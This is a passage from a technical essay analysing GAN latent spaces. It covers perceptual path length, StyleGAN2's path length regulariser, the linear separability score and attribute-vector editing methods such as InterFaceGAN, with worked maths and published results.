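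The paper tests this by discarding the codes where the generator is steepest. With small GANs trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, discarding the steepest 20% raised precision from 91.2% to 93.3%. The steepest codes gave ambiguous digits, including some between a 0 and a 6. But recall fell from 93.7% to 91.8%, and FID worsened from 24.3 to 33.1, so the method also removed useful images. The paper attributes the steep regions to gaps between kinds of image, which will exist even after perfect training. The experiment therefore supports the claim that bad images sit in steep regions better than it supports the explanation of how training puts them there.

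*Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?* (2018) provides evidence for the other half of the hypothesis, that distortion harms training. It examines the singular values of the generator's Jacobian, which are the amounts by which the image changes for a unit step along each of a set of perpendicular directions. A Jacobian is well conditioned if these amounts are similar. GANs with better-conditioned Jacobians tended to have better FID, and a training penalty that improved the conditioning also improved the average FID and made repeated runs more consistent. The penalty result is stronger evidence than a correlation because it came from an intervention. However, conditioning differs from PPL, since a generator can change the image slowly on average and still be far more sensitive in some directions than in others.

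### The path length regulariser

Penalising PPL directly would reward a generator for always drawing the same image. Karras and colleagues instead added this term to the generator's loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w,\,y}\left(\left\|J_w^\top y\right\|_2 - a\right)^2$$

Here $J_w$ is the Jacobian of the synthesis network at the code $w$, $y$ is an image in which each colour value of each pixel is random Gaussian noise, and $a$ is a target length. The vector $J_w^\top y$ gives the direction in W that moves the image most strongly towards the noise pattern, and its length measures how strongly. The penalty is small when this length is about the same for every code and every noise pattern.

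At 1024 × 1024 pixels the Jacobian has about 1.6 billion entries, but training never has to form it, because

$$J_w^\top y = \nabla_w\,(g(w)\cdot y).$$

The program generates an image, multiplies each of its values by the corresponding value in the noise image, and adds up the products. Ordinary backpropagation from this sum to $w$ then gives all 512 entries of the vector. Training on the penalty requires differentiating a second time, which takes a lot of computation. Karras and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only once every eight training steps and multiplied it by eight to compensate. They also gave it a weight of $\ln 2 / (r^2(\ln r - \ln 2))$ at resolution $r$, about one ten-millionth at full size. The factor $r^2$ offsets the squared gradient, which grows with the number of pixels.

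The target $a$ makes the penalty act on codes where the image changes too little as well as on those where it changes too much. It starts at zero and follows a running average of the measured lengths. When the researchers fixed it in advance, results varied more between runs, and they warned that early training could go into rescaling the weights to match the target. With a moving target, however, $a$ would shrink to zero and the penalty would vanish if the image stopped changing with the code altogether, so training still relies on the discriminator to prevent this.

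### Equal singular values and preserved lengths

Karras and colleagues proved that, in a space of many dimensions, the penalty is lowest when all singular values of the Jacobian are equal. The proof first splits the Jacobian into rotations and a set of singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{512}$. Rotating Gaussian noise gives Gaussian noise again, and rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so the rotations drop out. What remains is

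$$\left\|J_w^\top y\right\|_2 \;\sim\; \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{512} \sigma_i^2\, \tilde{y}_i^2},$$

where the $\tilde{y}_i$ are 512 independent Gaussian numbers and $\sim$ means that both sides have the same distribution. If all the singular values equal $\sigma$, the right-hand side is about $22.6\sigma$ for almost every draw, 22.6 being the typical length of a Gaussian code in 512 dimensions, and setting $\sigma = a/22.6$ makes the penalty almost zero. If the singular values differ, the result depends on the direction of $\tilde{y}$, so it varies from draw to draw and the penalty is higher.

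A generator with equal singular values everywhere would preserve the lengths of curves, up to a constant factor. Let $u(t)$ be a curve in W. As the code moves along it, the image changes at the rate $|J_w u'(t)| = \sigma|u'(t)|$, so the total length of the image's path is

$$\int |J_w u'(t)|\,dt = \sigma \int |u'(t)|\,dt.$$

Every curve becomes $\sigma$ times as long. A straight line is the shortest path between two codes, so its images would also form the shortest path between the two end images, among paths made of images the generator can produce. An interpolation could not put glasses on a face and take them off again if the generator could produce a shorter path without them.

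Training didn't reach this ideal. Karras and colleagues found that the penalty brought the singular values closer together, especially for cars, but didn't make them equal. They doubted that a map of this kind could represent all the images. One reason for doubt is that a length-preserving map can bend flat space but not stretch it, just as a sheet of paper can be rolled into a tube but not wrapped smoothly around a ball. The set of realistic faces may not have a shape that such a map can cover.

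The penalty also pushes only weakly towards equal singular values. Kelkar and Anastasio (2021), in *Prior Image-Constrained Reconstruction using Style-Based Generative Models*, note that in high dimensions the length $\|J_w^\top y\|_2$ is close to $\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$, the overall size of the Jacobian. Suppose that only 50 of the 512 directions affected the image, all equally. The length would then vary by about 10% from one noise image to the next, compared with 3% if all 512 directions mattered equally. The difference in the penalty is small, so its main effect is probably to make the overall size similar from code to code. Even that remained uneven in a StyleGAN2 that Kelkar and Anastasio trained on brain scans, where the size averaged about 80.1 and typically deviated from this by 16.7. (They drew a separate code for each layer, which may have widened the spread.)

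Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured sensitivity with LPIPS instead of pixel distance for several GANs, including both versions of StyleGAN. Squared sensitivities along different directions spanned five to ten orders of magnitude, and a few directions accounted for most of the change in the image. An average over random directions can hide this unevenness, because each random direction is a mixture of all the others, and such mixtures have similar average sensitivities. Wang and Ponce called this an "illusion of isotropy".

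### Effects on PPL, FID and inversion

Karras and colleagues introduced the changes to StyleGAN one after another. The PPL scores below use path endpoints in W and the whole image. The original StyleGAN scores 212.1 on FFHQ here, compared with 195.9 in the earlier paper, which cropped the images.

| Generator | FFHQ, FID | FFHQ, PPL | Cars, FID | Cars, PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 4.40 | 212.1 | 3.27 | 1484.5 |
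| + new normalisation of the weights | 4.39 | 175.4 | 3.04 | 862.4 |
| + less frequent regularisation | 4.38 | 158.0 | 2.83 | 981.6 |
| + path length regulariser | 4.34 | 122.5 | 3.43 | 651.2 |
| + new network architectures | 3.31 | 124.5 | 3.19 | 471.2 |
| + larger networks (StyleGAN2) | 2.84 | 145.0 | 2.32 | 415.5 |

On FFHQ, the regulariser cut PPL from 158.0 to 122.5 and left FID almost unchanged. On cars, it cut PPL from 981.6 to 651.2, but FID rose from 2.83 to 3.43 and recall fell from 0.493 to 0.452. Karras and colleagues took this as a sign of a trade-off between PPL and FID in datasets less structured than FFHQ. The drop in recall is consistent with the risk that a generator becomes smoother partly by producing less varied images.

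Other changes also lowered PPL. For cars, the new normalisation alone reduced it from 1484.5 to 862.4, a bigger drop than the regulariser achieved. The last step, which enlarged the networks, is hard to reconcile with PPL as a measure of quality. On FFHQ, it improved FID from 3.31 to 2.84 but raised PPL from 124.5 to 145.0. Finer detail may again explain the rise. PPL is therefore better at detecting malformed objects than at ranking good generators.

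Karras and colleagues also reported that the smoother generator was easier to invert. They searched W for a code that reproduced a target image, starting from the average code, and measured the LPIPS distance between the target and the reconstruction. StyleGAN2 could reproduce its own images almost perfectly, whereas the original StyleGAN often got the backgrounds wrong. Reconstructions of real photographs still differed visibly from the originals. A smoother generator should help because gradient descent struggles when one direction changes the image far more than another, since a step small enough for the first is too small for the second. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the regulariser, because the two generators differ in other ways. In *Shape, Pose, and Appearance from a Single Image* (2022), a version of the penalty that needed less computation was used in a generator of 3D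 objects, and it allowed inversion to take much larger, and therefore fewer, steps.

Later generators have dropped the penalty. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), which introduced StyleGAN3, reports that restoring it worsened FID from 4.62 to 5.00 in one version and from 4.50 to 5.98 in another. StyleGAN3 was meant to stop hair and skin texture from sticking to fixed places on the screen while the head moves. The paper argues that a penalty on pixel changes encourages this, because texture that stays in place changes fewer pixels. In the tests, however, restoring the penalty slightly improved the scores for consistent movement. The researchers suspected this was because the images had become blurrier.

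*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* describes the path length penalty as an aid to image manipulation and omits it. Its generator reached an FID of 2.75 on FFHQ at 256 × 256 pixels, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. A GAN can therefore reach a good FID without the penalty, although FID did not distinguish the cats and cars above.

### Smoothness and interpretable features

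Some later work treats the regulariser as a tool for disentanglement. *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024), which applies the idea of a length-preserving map to diffusion models, describes the original penalty as motivated by a disentangled and smoother latent space. Karras and colleagues had argued for it on grounds of image quality and good conditioning, and the formula gives little reason to expect disentanglement as well.

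Rotating W shows why. Replace each code $w$ with $Rw$, where $R$ is a rotation, and let the synthesis network undo the rotation before it draws the image. The Jacobian becomes $J_w R^\top$, and

$$\left\|(J_w R^\top)^\top y\right\|_2 = \left\|R J_w^\top y\right\|_2 = \left\|J_w^\top y\right\|_2.$$

Rotating the latent space does not change the path length penalty, so the regulariser cannot encourage individual coordinates to have meanings. For example, if age and smiling each had their own coordinate, a 45-degree rotation would mix them but leave the penalty the same.

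Path length regularization constrains angles, which PPL does not. If the generator preserved lengths, two directions in W would be perpendicular exactly when the pixel changes they cause have a dot product of zero. Adding glasses and recolouring hair affect mostly different pixels, so their directions would be close to perpendicular. Ageing and smiling both alter the skin around the mouth, so their directions might not be, even if the two attributes were unrelated in the training data. Pixel distance also gives a change in background brightness as much weight as an equally large change in the face. Karras and colleagues suggested that future work replace pixel distance with a distance between learned features.

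Experiments are needed to show whether lower PPL goes with straighter features. Karmali, Parihar and colleagues measured both in *Hierarchical Semantic Regularization of Latent Spaces in StyleGANs* (2022). Their regulariser uses a separate image network that has already learned general visual features from a large set of photographs. Small added networks predict those features from the generator's internal layers, and training penalises the errors. This lowered PPL by 16.19% on average across several datasets. For StyleGAN2 on FFHQ, PPL fell from 175.09 to 144.59 and FID improved from 3.92 to 3.74. With a variant of StyleGAN2 designed for small datasets, PPL fell from 163.11 to 131.41, but FID worsened from 4.30 to 5.26.

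They also tested the two regularisers separately and together on 389 dog faces. PPL was 75.63 with neither, 59.27 with path length regularisation, 58.60 with their own penalty and 48.02 with both. Their penalty doesn't involve the Jacobian, yet it smoothed the generator about as much as path length regularisation, which was designed for that purpose.

Because PPL does not measure linearity, Karmali and colleagues devised an attribute linearity score. They moved along a straight line between two codes, $w_t = (1-t)w_0 + t w_1$, and recorded an attribute classifier's score $C$ at regular intervals. They then averaged the squared difference from a straight-line change:

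$$\left[C(g(w_t)) - (1-t)\,C(g(w_0)) - t\,C(g(w_1))\right]^2$$

If this were zero on every line, the classifier's score would change linearly, with the form $n \cdot w + b$.

For generators trained on 10,000 faces, the average linearity score over six attributes improved from 1.59 to 1.32. Smiling improved most, from 1.48 to 0.99. Age improved only from 1.18 to 1.15, although PPL fell by 23% on the same dataset. Smoothness and linearity can therefore improve together, but a large gain in smoothness does not guarantee a large gain in linearity for any given attribute. FID also worsened, from 7.16 to 8.08, and the linearity score, like PPL, can improve because the images become more alike. Even a perfect score would not rule out a smile appearing every time a face was made older. The baseline generator already used path length regularisation, so the result doesn't show how that penalty affects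 linearity.

### PPL in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use PPL, mostly to compare interpolations in models other than GANs. *Revisiting Diffusion Autoencoder Training for Image Reconstruction Quality* (2025) keeps StyleGAN's formula, with its squared step, but divides each path into equal intervals instead of sampling random points. *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* (2025) instead defines PPL as the average length of a path, measured in VGG-19 features. It reports 3.12 for its curved routes through Stable Diffusion's images and 3.17 for straight lines, a difference smaller than the reported variation of either figure. These scores cannot be compared with StyleGAN's, which are averages of squared speed.

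Other papers use related measures under different names. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) compares routes between two images by the LPIPS change from one frame to the next, which was 0.51 for straight lines and 0.48 for spherical interpolation. Its own route scored lower, as expected, because the method minimises a similar quantity. *What Matters for Diffusion-Friendly Latent Manifold?* (2026) uses the LPIPS change after a small random step to judge whether an autoencoder's latent space will suit a diffusion model. This measure is close to StyleGAN2's per-image score, and both concern the decoder's stability rather than the meaning of any direction.

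A low score doesn't always go with better images. In an experiment on handwritten digits, *Beyond Unimodal Bases* (2026) compares several routes between pairs of images. The route whose intermediate images were closest to real digits, as measured by a classifier's features, was longer and less even than the alternatives. A short path between two different digits may pass through shapes that are neither digit, and avoiding those shapes can require a longer path.

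## Linear separability of attributes

Perceptual path length measures visible changes of every kind, from a smile to a shift in the lighting. Karras and colleagues paired it with linear separability, which covers only named attributes. If smiling varies along a straight line in the latent space, a hyperplane should separate the codes of smiling faces from all the others. The linear separability score measures how close hyperplanes come to separating the codes this way for the 40 CelebA attributes.

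### From 200,000 images to one score

The calculation deals with one attribute at a time:

1. Draw 200,000 random codes, generate an image from each, and run the attribute classifier on the images.
2. Rank the images by the classifier's confidence and discard the less confident half. This leaves 100,000 codes, each with a label $Y$ (smiling or not smiling).
3. Fit a linear support vector machine that predicts the label from the code, using $z$ to test Z and $w$ to test W.
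4. Note on which side $X$ of the fitted hyperplane each code lies, and compute the conditional entropy $H(Y|X)$.

Conditional entropy, as Scholarpedia's *Mutual information* defines it, is the average uncertainty about one variable after observing another. Here it is

$$H(Y|X) = -\sum_x P(x) \sum_y P(y|x) \ln P(y|x).$$

It equals 0 if the side always determines the label. For an attribute that half the images have, it reaches $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ if the side gives no information. The final score combines all 40 attributes:

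$$\text{separability} = \exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{40} H(Y_i|X_i)\right)$$

Karras and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm. A program can measure entropy in bits (base 2) and get the same score, as long as it raises 2 to the total instead of $e$. If the published scores came from a program that measured bits but used $e$, every entropy inferred from them would be about 44% too high. The figures below assume natural logarithms and a matching exponential.

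The exponential of a sum is a product, so each attribute multiplies the score by a factor between 1 and 2. This factor is the effective number of labels still possible once we know which side of the hyperplane a point is on. It is 1 if the side determines the label and 2 if both labels remain equally likely. With 40 attributes, the score therefore ranges from 1, which is perfect, to $2^{40}$, about 1.1 trillion.

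### What a score of 3.79 means

Take an attribute that half the retained images have, and suppose that 5% of the codes on each side of the hyperplane have the wrong label. The remaining entropy is

$$-0.05 \ln 0.05 - 0.95 \ln 0.95 \approx 0.20.$$

Forty hyperplanes that are each right 95% of the time would score $e^{40 \times 0.1985}$, or about 2,800. The final StyleGAN scored 3.79 in W. Since $\ln 3.79 \approx 1.33$, the average per attribute is about 0.033. If all 40 attributes were evenly split and equally hard to separate, the hyperplanes would be wrong about 0.5% of the time.

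The average may hide large differences between attributes. A model with 38 perfectly separable attributes and two evenly split ones with useless hyperplanes would score 4, almost the same as StyleGAN. Karras and colleagues published only the totals, so we can't tell which attributes account for the remaining uncertainty.

Rare attributes hardly affect the score. If 1% of the retained images show an attribute, the uncertainty before anyone looks at the code is only

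$$-0.01 \ln 0.01 - 0.99 \ln 0.99 \approx 0.056,$$

and a useless hyperplane leaves it there. An evenly split attribute with a hyperplane that is right 99% of the time contributes exactly the same amount. The score thus treats a complete failure on a rare attribute like a near-perfect success on a common one. Forty attributes this rare would score 9.4 even if the latent space had no usable direction for any of them, which is better than the 10.78 that the traditional generator achieved in Z.

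CelebA's list also contains common attributes, such as smiling, so rarity alone can't explain StyleGAN's results. But because rarity still affects scores, they are comparable only between generators whose images show the attributes about equally often. The generators that Karras and colleagues compared roughly meet this condition because they were all trained on FFHQ.

### StyleGAN's results

The table converts each score into an average entropy per attribute. The last column gives the error rate that would produce the score if all the attributes were evenly split and equally hard.

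| Generator | Space | Separability | Entropy per attribute | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, no mapping network | Z | 10.78 | 0.059 | 1.1% |
| Traditional, 8-layer mapping network | Z | 170.29 | 0.128 | 2.8% |
| Same generator | W | 6.52 | 0.047 | 0.8% |
| Style-based, no mapping network | Z | 9.88 | 0.057 | 1.0% |
| Style-based, 1-layer mapping network | W | 6.81 | 0.048 | 0.8% |
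| Style-based, 2-layer mapping network | W | 6.25 | 0.046 | 0.8% |
| Style-based, 8-layer mapping network (final StyleGAN) | W | 3.79 | 0.033 | 0.5% |

Within a single network, W is far more separable than Z. The traditional generator with a mapping network scored 170.29 in Z and 6.52 in W. NVIDIA's notes for the released StyleGAN, copied on Ecosyste.ms' *StyleGAN*, report 165.01 in Z and 3.74 in W. The images and their labels are the same in both spaces, so the difference must come from how the mapping network rearranges the codes.

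As with PPL, much of this contrast exists because attributes became less separable in Z. Adding a mapping network to the traditional generator raised its score in Z from 10.78 to 170.29, a factor of almost 16. An increase that large could come either from four evenly split attributes going from perfectly separable to completely inseparable, or from a modest decline in the separability of all forty.

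W's advantage looks smaller when compared with the Z of a generator that has no mapping network. For the traditional design, the score improved from 10.78 in Z to 6.52 in W, a factor of 1.65, which is less than one evenly split attribute can account for. The final StyleGAN's score of 3.79 is a clearer improvement, though two such attributes could still account for it.

These figures also bear on the argument that Z must be curved because the data lack some combinations of features. Without a mapping network, Z scored about 10 in both designs, so hyperplanes already separated the retained codes quite well. Any curvature that the missing combinations forced on Z did not badly disturb most of the common attributes on CelebA's list. This fits the earlier point that uneven data only require the boundaries to tilt, and that they need to bend only when a combination is almost entirely absent.

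Mapping network depth affected separability more than it affected PPL. The separability score was 6.81 with one mapping layer, 6.25 with two and 3.79 with eight. Karras and colleagues read this as support for their hypothesis that the synthesis network favours a disentangled input. We would expect this trend if training used the extra layers to straighten W. The evidence would be stronger if they had tracked separability during training, as they did PPL, or repeated the training runs. With one score for each design, we don't know how much the score would vary between runs of the same design.

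### Where separability and PPL disagree

Several changes to the generator affected only one score or moved the two in opposite directions. PPL in the table is measured over full paths, and lower is better for both scores.

| Change | PPL | Separability |
|---|---|---|
| From the traditional generator in Z to the style-based one in W, without noise inputs | 412.0 → 446.2 | 10.78 → 3.61 |
| Adding noise inputs | 446.2 → 200.5 | 3.61 → 3.54 |
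| Training with 50% mixed codes | 200.5 → 231.5 | 3.54 → 3.51 |
| Deepening the mapping network from 2 to 8 layers | 217.8 → 234.0 | 6.25 → 3.79 |
| From the released StyleGAN to StyleGAN2 | 233.3 → 126.9 | 3.74 → 4.27 |

Noise inputs more than halved PPL and left separability almost unchanged. This fits the view that PPL fell because the noise inputs took over the placement of hairs, which does not affect whether a classifier labels a face as smiling or bearded. The drop in separability from 3.61 to 3.54 is too small to interpret, since the scores reported for the final StyleGAN differ by almost as much, with 3.79 in the paper and 3.74 in the notes for the released network.

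The StyleGAN2 figures come from the notes that Karras and colleagues published with its code. They list separability as "154.2 / 4.27", evidently for Z and W in that order. W became much smoother, with PPL falling by almost half, but its separability got slightly worse. A single evenly split attribute could account for that change if its hyperplane's error rate rose from zero to 3%.

The two scores can diverge because PPL depends on how fast the image changes, while separability depends on the shape of the boundary between labels. If glasses appear abruptly as the code crosses a hyperplane, PPL rises, but the codes with and without glasses are perfectly separable. If age increases gradually with distance from the average code, PPL can be low, but the codes of young faces form a ball surrounded by the codes of old ones, so no hyperplane can separate them.

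Separability tests more directly than PPL whether features vary along straight lines. PPL also includes every other visible change, and the effect of the noise inputs shows how large that part can be. But PPL is much faster to compute, taking 55 minutes on one graphics processor compared with 10 hours for separability, according to NVIDIA's notes. Borji counts PPL, but not separability, among the more popular GAN measures.

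### Random labels in 512 dimensions

With enough dimensions, a hyperplane can separate a set of points into two classes however they are labeled. In 512 dimensions, it can do this for any 513 points that don't all lie on one hyperplane, even if the labels are random. A low separability score would be meaningless if the same were true of 100,000 points.

Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 shows that it isn't. There are $2^N$ ways to put yes-or-no labels on $N$ points. For points in $d$ dimensions with no special alignments, hyperplanes can produce

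$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{N-1}{k}$$

of them. This is all of them up to $N = d + 1$ and exactly half at $N = 2(d+1)$, which is 1,026 points for a space of 512 dimensions. Well beyond that, the share collapses. For 100,000 points, hyperplanes can produce only about one labelling in $10^{28{,}700}$.

A low separability score doesn't require perfect separation, so we also need to know how well a hyperplane could fit random labels if some mistakes were allowed. Cover's count shows that hyperplanes can produce at most about $e^{3208}$ labellings of the 100,000 points. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on chance deviations, the probability that a given labelling agrees with coin-toss labels on at least 63% of the points is below $e^{-2 \times 100{,}000 \times 0.13^2} = e^{-3380}$. Multiplying the two shows that the probability of any hyperplane doing this well is less than $e^{-170}$,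 which is zero for practical purposes. If hyperplanes misclassified 37% of the codes for each of forty attributes, the separability score would be in the hundreds of billions.

StyleGAN's 3.79 is therefore not a by-product of high dimension. Karras and colleagues fitted and scored each hyperplane on the same 100,000 codes, but this matters little because a hyperplane has only 513 adjustable numbers, too few to memorise that many evenly split labels. For very rare attributes, such as one found in only 100 of the 100,000 images, this argument no longer rules out a lucky fit, but an attribute that rare can add at most 0.008 to the total entropy.

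However, random labels are a weak baseline. Any attribute that tends to increase in some direction will be far easier to separate than random labels, even if its boundary is noticeably curved. For example, Karras and colleagues describe the loss of separability in the Z of generators with mapping networks as severe, yet the equivalent error rate is only 2.8%. The rate may be this low partly because the calculation excludes the hardest codes.

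### Discarded images, classifier errors and the choice of attributes

Discarding the less confident half of the images presumably keeps doubtful labels out of the calculation. A classifier's label for a half-formed smile is close to arbitrary, so a mismatch with that label is poor evidence of a flaw in the latent space. But half-formed smiles are also the images most likely to lie near the boundary between smiling and not smiling, where most of a hyperplane's errors occur.

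A simple model shows how much discarding the less confident half of the images can matter. Suppose half the images have an attribute, and the classifier's output and the code's position along the hyperplane's normal vector follow a joint Gaussian distribution with a correlation of 0.94. The hyperplane then puts about 11% of all codes on the wrong side, but only about 0.5% of the codes in the confident half. With forty such attributes, the separability score would be about 1.1 million on all the codes and about 3.6 on the confident half. StyleGAN's score of 3.79 is therefore compatible with hyperplanes that mislabel about 11% of all codes.

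The effect of discarding half the images depends on the attribute. It should change little for glasses, because most faces either clearly have them or clearly don't. Age is continuous, so the discarded half would contain most of the middle-aged faces. Comparisons between generators are safer than the absolute numbers because the same rule applies to all of them, although it favours a generator that produces more clear-cut images. The omission matters most for editing faces, because a latent code moved from not smiling to smiling has to pass through the region that the score leaves out.

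The classifiers also make errors. Karras and colleagues trained each one on 150,000 CelebA-HQ images (counting repeats), using nearly the same architecture as the GAN's discriminator, but did not report its accuracy. Random mistakes make a latent space look less separable than it is. If the classifiers mislabelled one in 190 of the retained images at random, a space with perfectly flat boundaries and evenly split attributes would score about 3.79. It's quite possible, then, that much of StyleGAN's remaining entropy comes from classifier errors.

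Systematic mistakes can have the opposite effect. If a classifier has learned to recognise masculinity partly by short hair, its labels will reflect a mixture of masculinity and hair length. A hyperplane that separates those labels cleanly would give masculinity an excellent score even if masculinity itself had a curved boundary. Karras and colleagues used the same 40 classifiers for every generator, which makes the comparisons fairer but doesn't remove this problem, because the mixture may be easier to separate in one latent space than in another.

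The attributes are those that CelebA's annotators labelled. They don't include head pose or lighting, although both change a face a great deal. Five of them describe facial hair: beard (recorded as its absence), goatee, moustache, sideburns and stubble. If one direction in W makes facial hair easy to separate, it can improve the score through all five. Some other labels, such as "attractive", depend heavily on who is judging.

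PPL can be computed for any image dataset without known factors of variation. Karras and colleagues make the same claim for separability, but it needs a trained classifier for every attribute, and therefore labelled photographs. They reported it only for faces. To measure it for cars or cats, someone would first have to choose the attributes and label enough images to train the classifiers.

The score also evaluates each attribute separately and ignores the angles between their hyperplanes, so an invertible linear transformation of the latent space would not change which separations are possible. For example, CelebA labels lipstick and heavy make-up separately, but the two often occur together. If both had almost the same hyperplane in W, each could be nearly perfectly separable and the score would be excellent, but moving a code across that hyperplane would tend to add both.

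## Attribute vectors learned from labelled images

A hyperplane that separates smiling faces from the rest also suggests a way to add a smile, which is to move the code straight across it. The normal vector then serves as the attribute vector, and the edit is

$$z' = z + \alpha n,$$

where $n$ has length 1 and $\alpha$ is the step size. A negative $\alpha$ moves the code the other way. The same formula works in W, with $w$ in place of $z$. Every face gets the same vector, so the method assumes that smiling lies in about the same direction wherever the code starts. Separability only requires that the code predict the attribute. An edit also requires that changing the code change the attribute.

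### Arithmetic with a few averaged codes

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) made the first edits of this kind in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*. Their model, DCGAN, generated small images from codes of 100 uniformly distributed numbers. They borrowed the idea from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". In one example, they subtracted the average code for women with neutral faces from the average for smiling women, then added the average for men with neutral faces. The generator turned the result into an image of a smiling man. The same arithmetic on pixels produced a noisy overlap because the faces weren't aligned.

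The arithmetic was unstable with one face per concept but consistent with three. Averaging helps because it weakens whatever the chosen faces don't share, such as their backgrounds. It also corrects the length of the result. Adding and subtracting three independent codes triples the variance of every coordinate, so the result is about 1.7 times as long as an ordinary code. Averaging three codes per concept divides that variance by three, which restores the usual length.

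Radford and colleagues also built a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right. Adding it in varying amounts to random codes turned the faces. Their evidence is a set of example images, and vectors from so few faces contain a lot of random error. If three faces lie 2 units to one side of a boundary and three lie 2 units to the other, where a unit is one coordinate's standard deviation, their averages differ by 4 units perpendicular to the boundary but by about 8 units in the other directions combined, purely by chance. Labelling thousands of codes makes this error small.

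### Class means and normal vectors

With many labelled codes, there are two common ways to compute an attribute vector. One is to subtract the average code without the attribute from the average code with it:

$$n_{\text{mean}} \propto \frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{i \in +} z_i - \frac{1}{N^-}\sum_{i \in -} z_i$$

The other method is to fit a hyperplane that separates the two classes and take its normal vector. In Z, the two methods should give the same direction if the attribute depends only on the position $n \cdot z$ along some direction $n$. A Gaussian code's position along $n$ is independent of its position along any perpendicular direction, so the two class averages differ only along $n$.

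A linear support vector machine can give either answer, depending on its settings. The normal vector it fits is a weighted sum of the training codes,

$$n \propto \sum_i a_i y_i z_i, \qquad 0 \le a_i \le C,$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $C$ is the penalty for codes on the wrong side of the margin. Codes well outside the margin get a weight of zero, so the boundary normally depends on the hard cases. If $C$ is very small, the margin becomes so wide that every code lies inside it and gets the same weight. With classes of equal size, the sum is then just the difference between the class means, as Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls*, point out.

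The choice matters when the labelled examples are unbalanced. If most of the smiling faces in a sample are women, the difference of means also includes whatever distinguishes women's codes from men's. A classifier with weak regularisation can ignore that part if it doesn't help to predict the smile. *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) tested this with CelebA photographs in which smiling was correlated with being female and young. Stronger regularisation of the linear classifier tilted its normal vector further towards the other two attributes, and the edits changed those attributes more visibly.

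Doubinsky and colleagues found the opposite on balanced data, where stronger regularisation reduced side effects. They had selected 1,000 codes so that every combination of glasses, gender, smile and age occurred about equally often. On such a sample, the difference of means doesn't pick up the other three attributes. It also averages over all the codes instead of relying on those that are hard to classify. The difference of means is therefore a good choice if the sample is balanced, but risky otherwise.

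The simpler vectors were also nearly as strong. Doubinsky and colleagues edited 2,000 codes in Progressive GAN, StyleGAN's predecessor, which has a traditional generator, and averaged the change in the attribute classifier's score. Differences of means changed the smile score by 0.36 and the age score by 0.14, compared with 0.37 and 0.15 for normal vectors fitted to an unbalanced sample. Differences of means had a weaker effect than normal vectors on glasses (0.32 against 0.39) and gender (0.42 against 0.50).

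### InterFaceGAN's procedure

The best-known method of this type is InterFaceGAN, which Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, applied to pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. It takes a finished generator and doesn't retrain it:

1. Draw 500,000 random codes and generate an image from each. The number is this large partly because Progressive GAN rarely draws glasses.
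2. Score every image with an attribute classifier trained on CelebA. For pose, the same network locates five points on the face, from which a program computes how far the head is turned.
3. For each attribute, sort the images by score and keep the 10,000 highest and the 10,000 lowest.
4. Fit a linear support vector machine to the codes of a random 70% of these, and keep the other 30% for testing.
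5. Scale the hyperplane's normal vector to length 1 and move codes along it.

Shen and colleagues also leave out the ambiguous faces, but they keep only 4% of the images, whereas Karras and colleagues keep 50%.

The procedure rests on the assumption that the attribute score $f$ is proportional to the code's position along the normal vector:

$$f(g(z)) = \lambda\, n \cdot z, \qquad \lambda > 0$$

Here $g$ is the whole generator. Because $n \cdot n = 1$, an edit then raises the score by exactly $\lambda\alpha$ for every face. The equation has no constant term, so the boundary passes through the origin, which implies that half of all random faces have the attribute. That can't be right for glasses, but the missing constant matters little for the vector, because adding one shifts the boundary without rotating it. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) report in *InterFaceGAN*, a longer version of the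 paper, that fitting a constant hardly changed the direction.

A copy of the program on Hugging Face shows that edits in Z set the code's position instead of adding a fixed step:

$$z' = z + (t - n \cdot z)\, n$$

By default, $t$ runs from $-3$ to $3$ in ten steps. Two faces that start at different ages therefore end at the same position along the age vector.

Labels can also come from people instead of a classifier. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) trained an encoder and used it to estimate a latent code for each of CelebA's labelled photographs. For each attribute, they fitted a linear classifier to 800 codes from photographs with the attribute and 800 from photographs without it. This avoids errors from an attribute classifier but introduces errors from the encoder, which was trained only on generated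 images.

### Accuracy on confident and ordinary faces

Shen and colleagues tested each hyperplane on the 6,000 held-out confident images and on the 480,000 images from the middle of the ranking. These are their results for Progressive GAN, with an added correlation explained in the next paragraphs.

| Attribute | Confident images | All other images | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 100.0% | 90.3% | 0.96 |
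| Gender | 98.7% | 84.2% | 0.89 |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6% | 80.1% | 0.82 |
| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% | 0.79 |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% | 0.73 |

Shen and colleagues concluded that a hyperplane can separate the two groups well for each attribute. But if the score were exactly proportional to $n \cdot z$, the right hyperplane would classify every image correctly, including the ambiguous ones. An accuracy of 75% means the age score also depends heavily on something besides the position along $n$.

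To estimate how much, suppose that the score and the position follow a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation $r$, as in the earlier model of StyleGAN's separability score. If the boundary splits the images evenly, the two agree on the label with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

The last column shows $r$, calculated with the extreme images counted back in. Its square is the share of the score's variance that the position explains, about 92% for pose and 54% for age. A linear score therefore approximates pose closely but age only roughly.

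High accuracy on confident images proves little. Under the same model, a hyperplane with a correlation of 0.73 would still be right on about 99% of the highest- and lowest-scoring 2% of images, even though its direction explains only about half of the variation in how old faces look.

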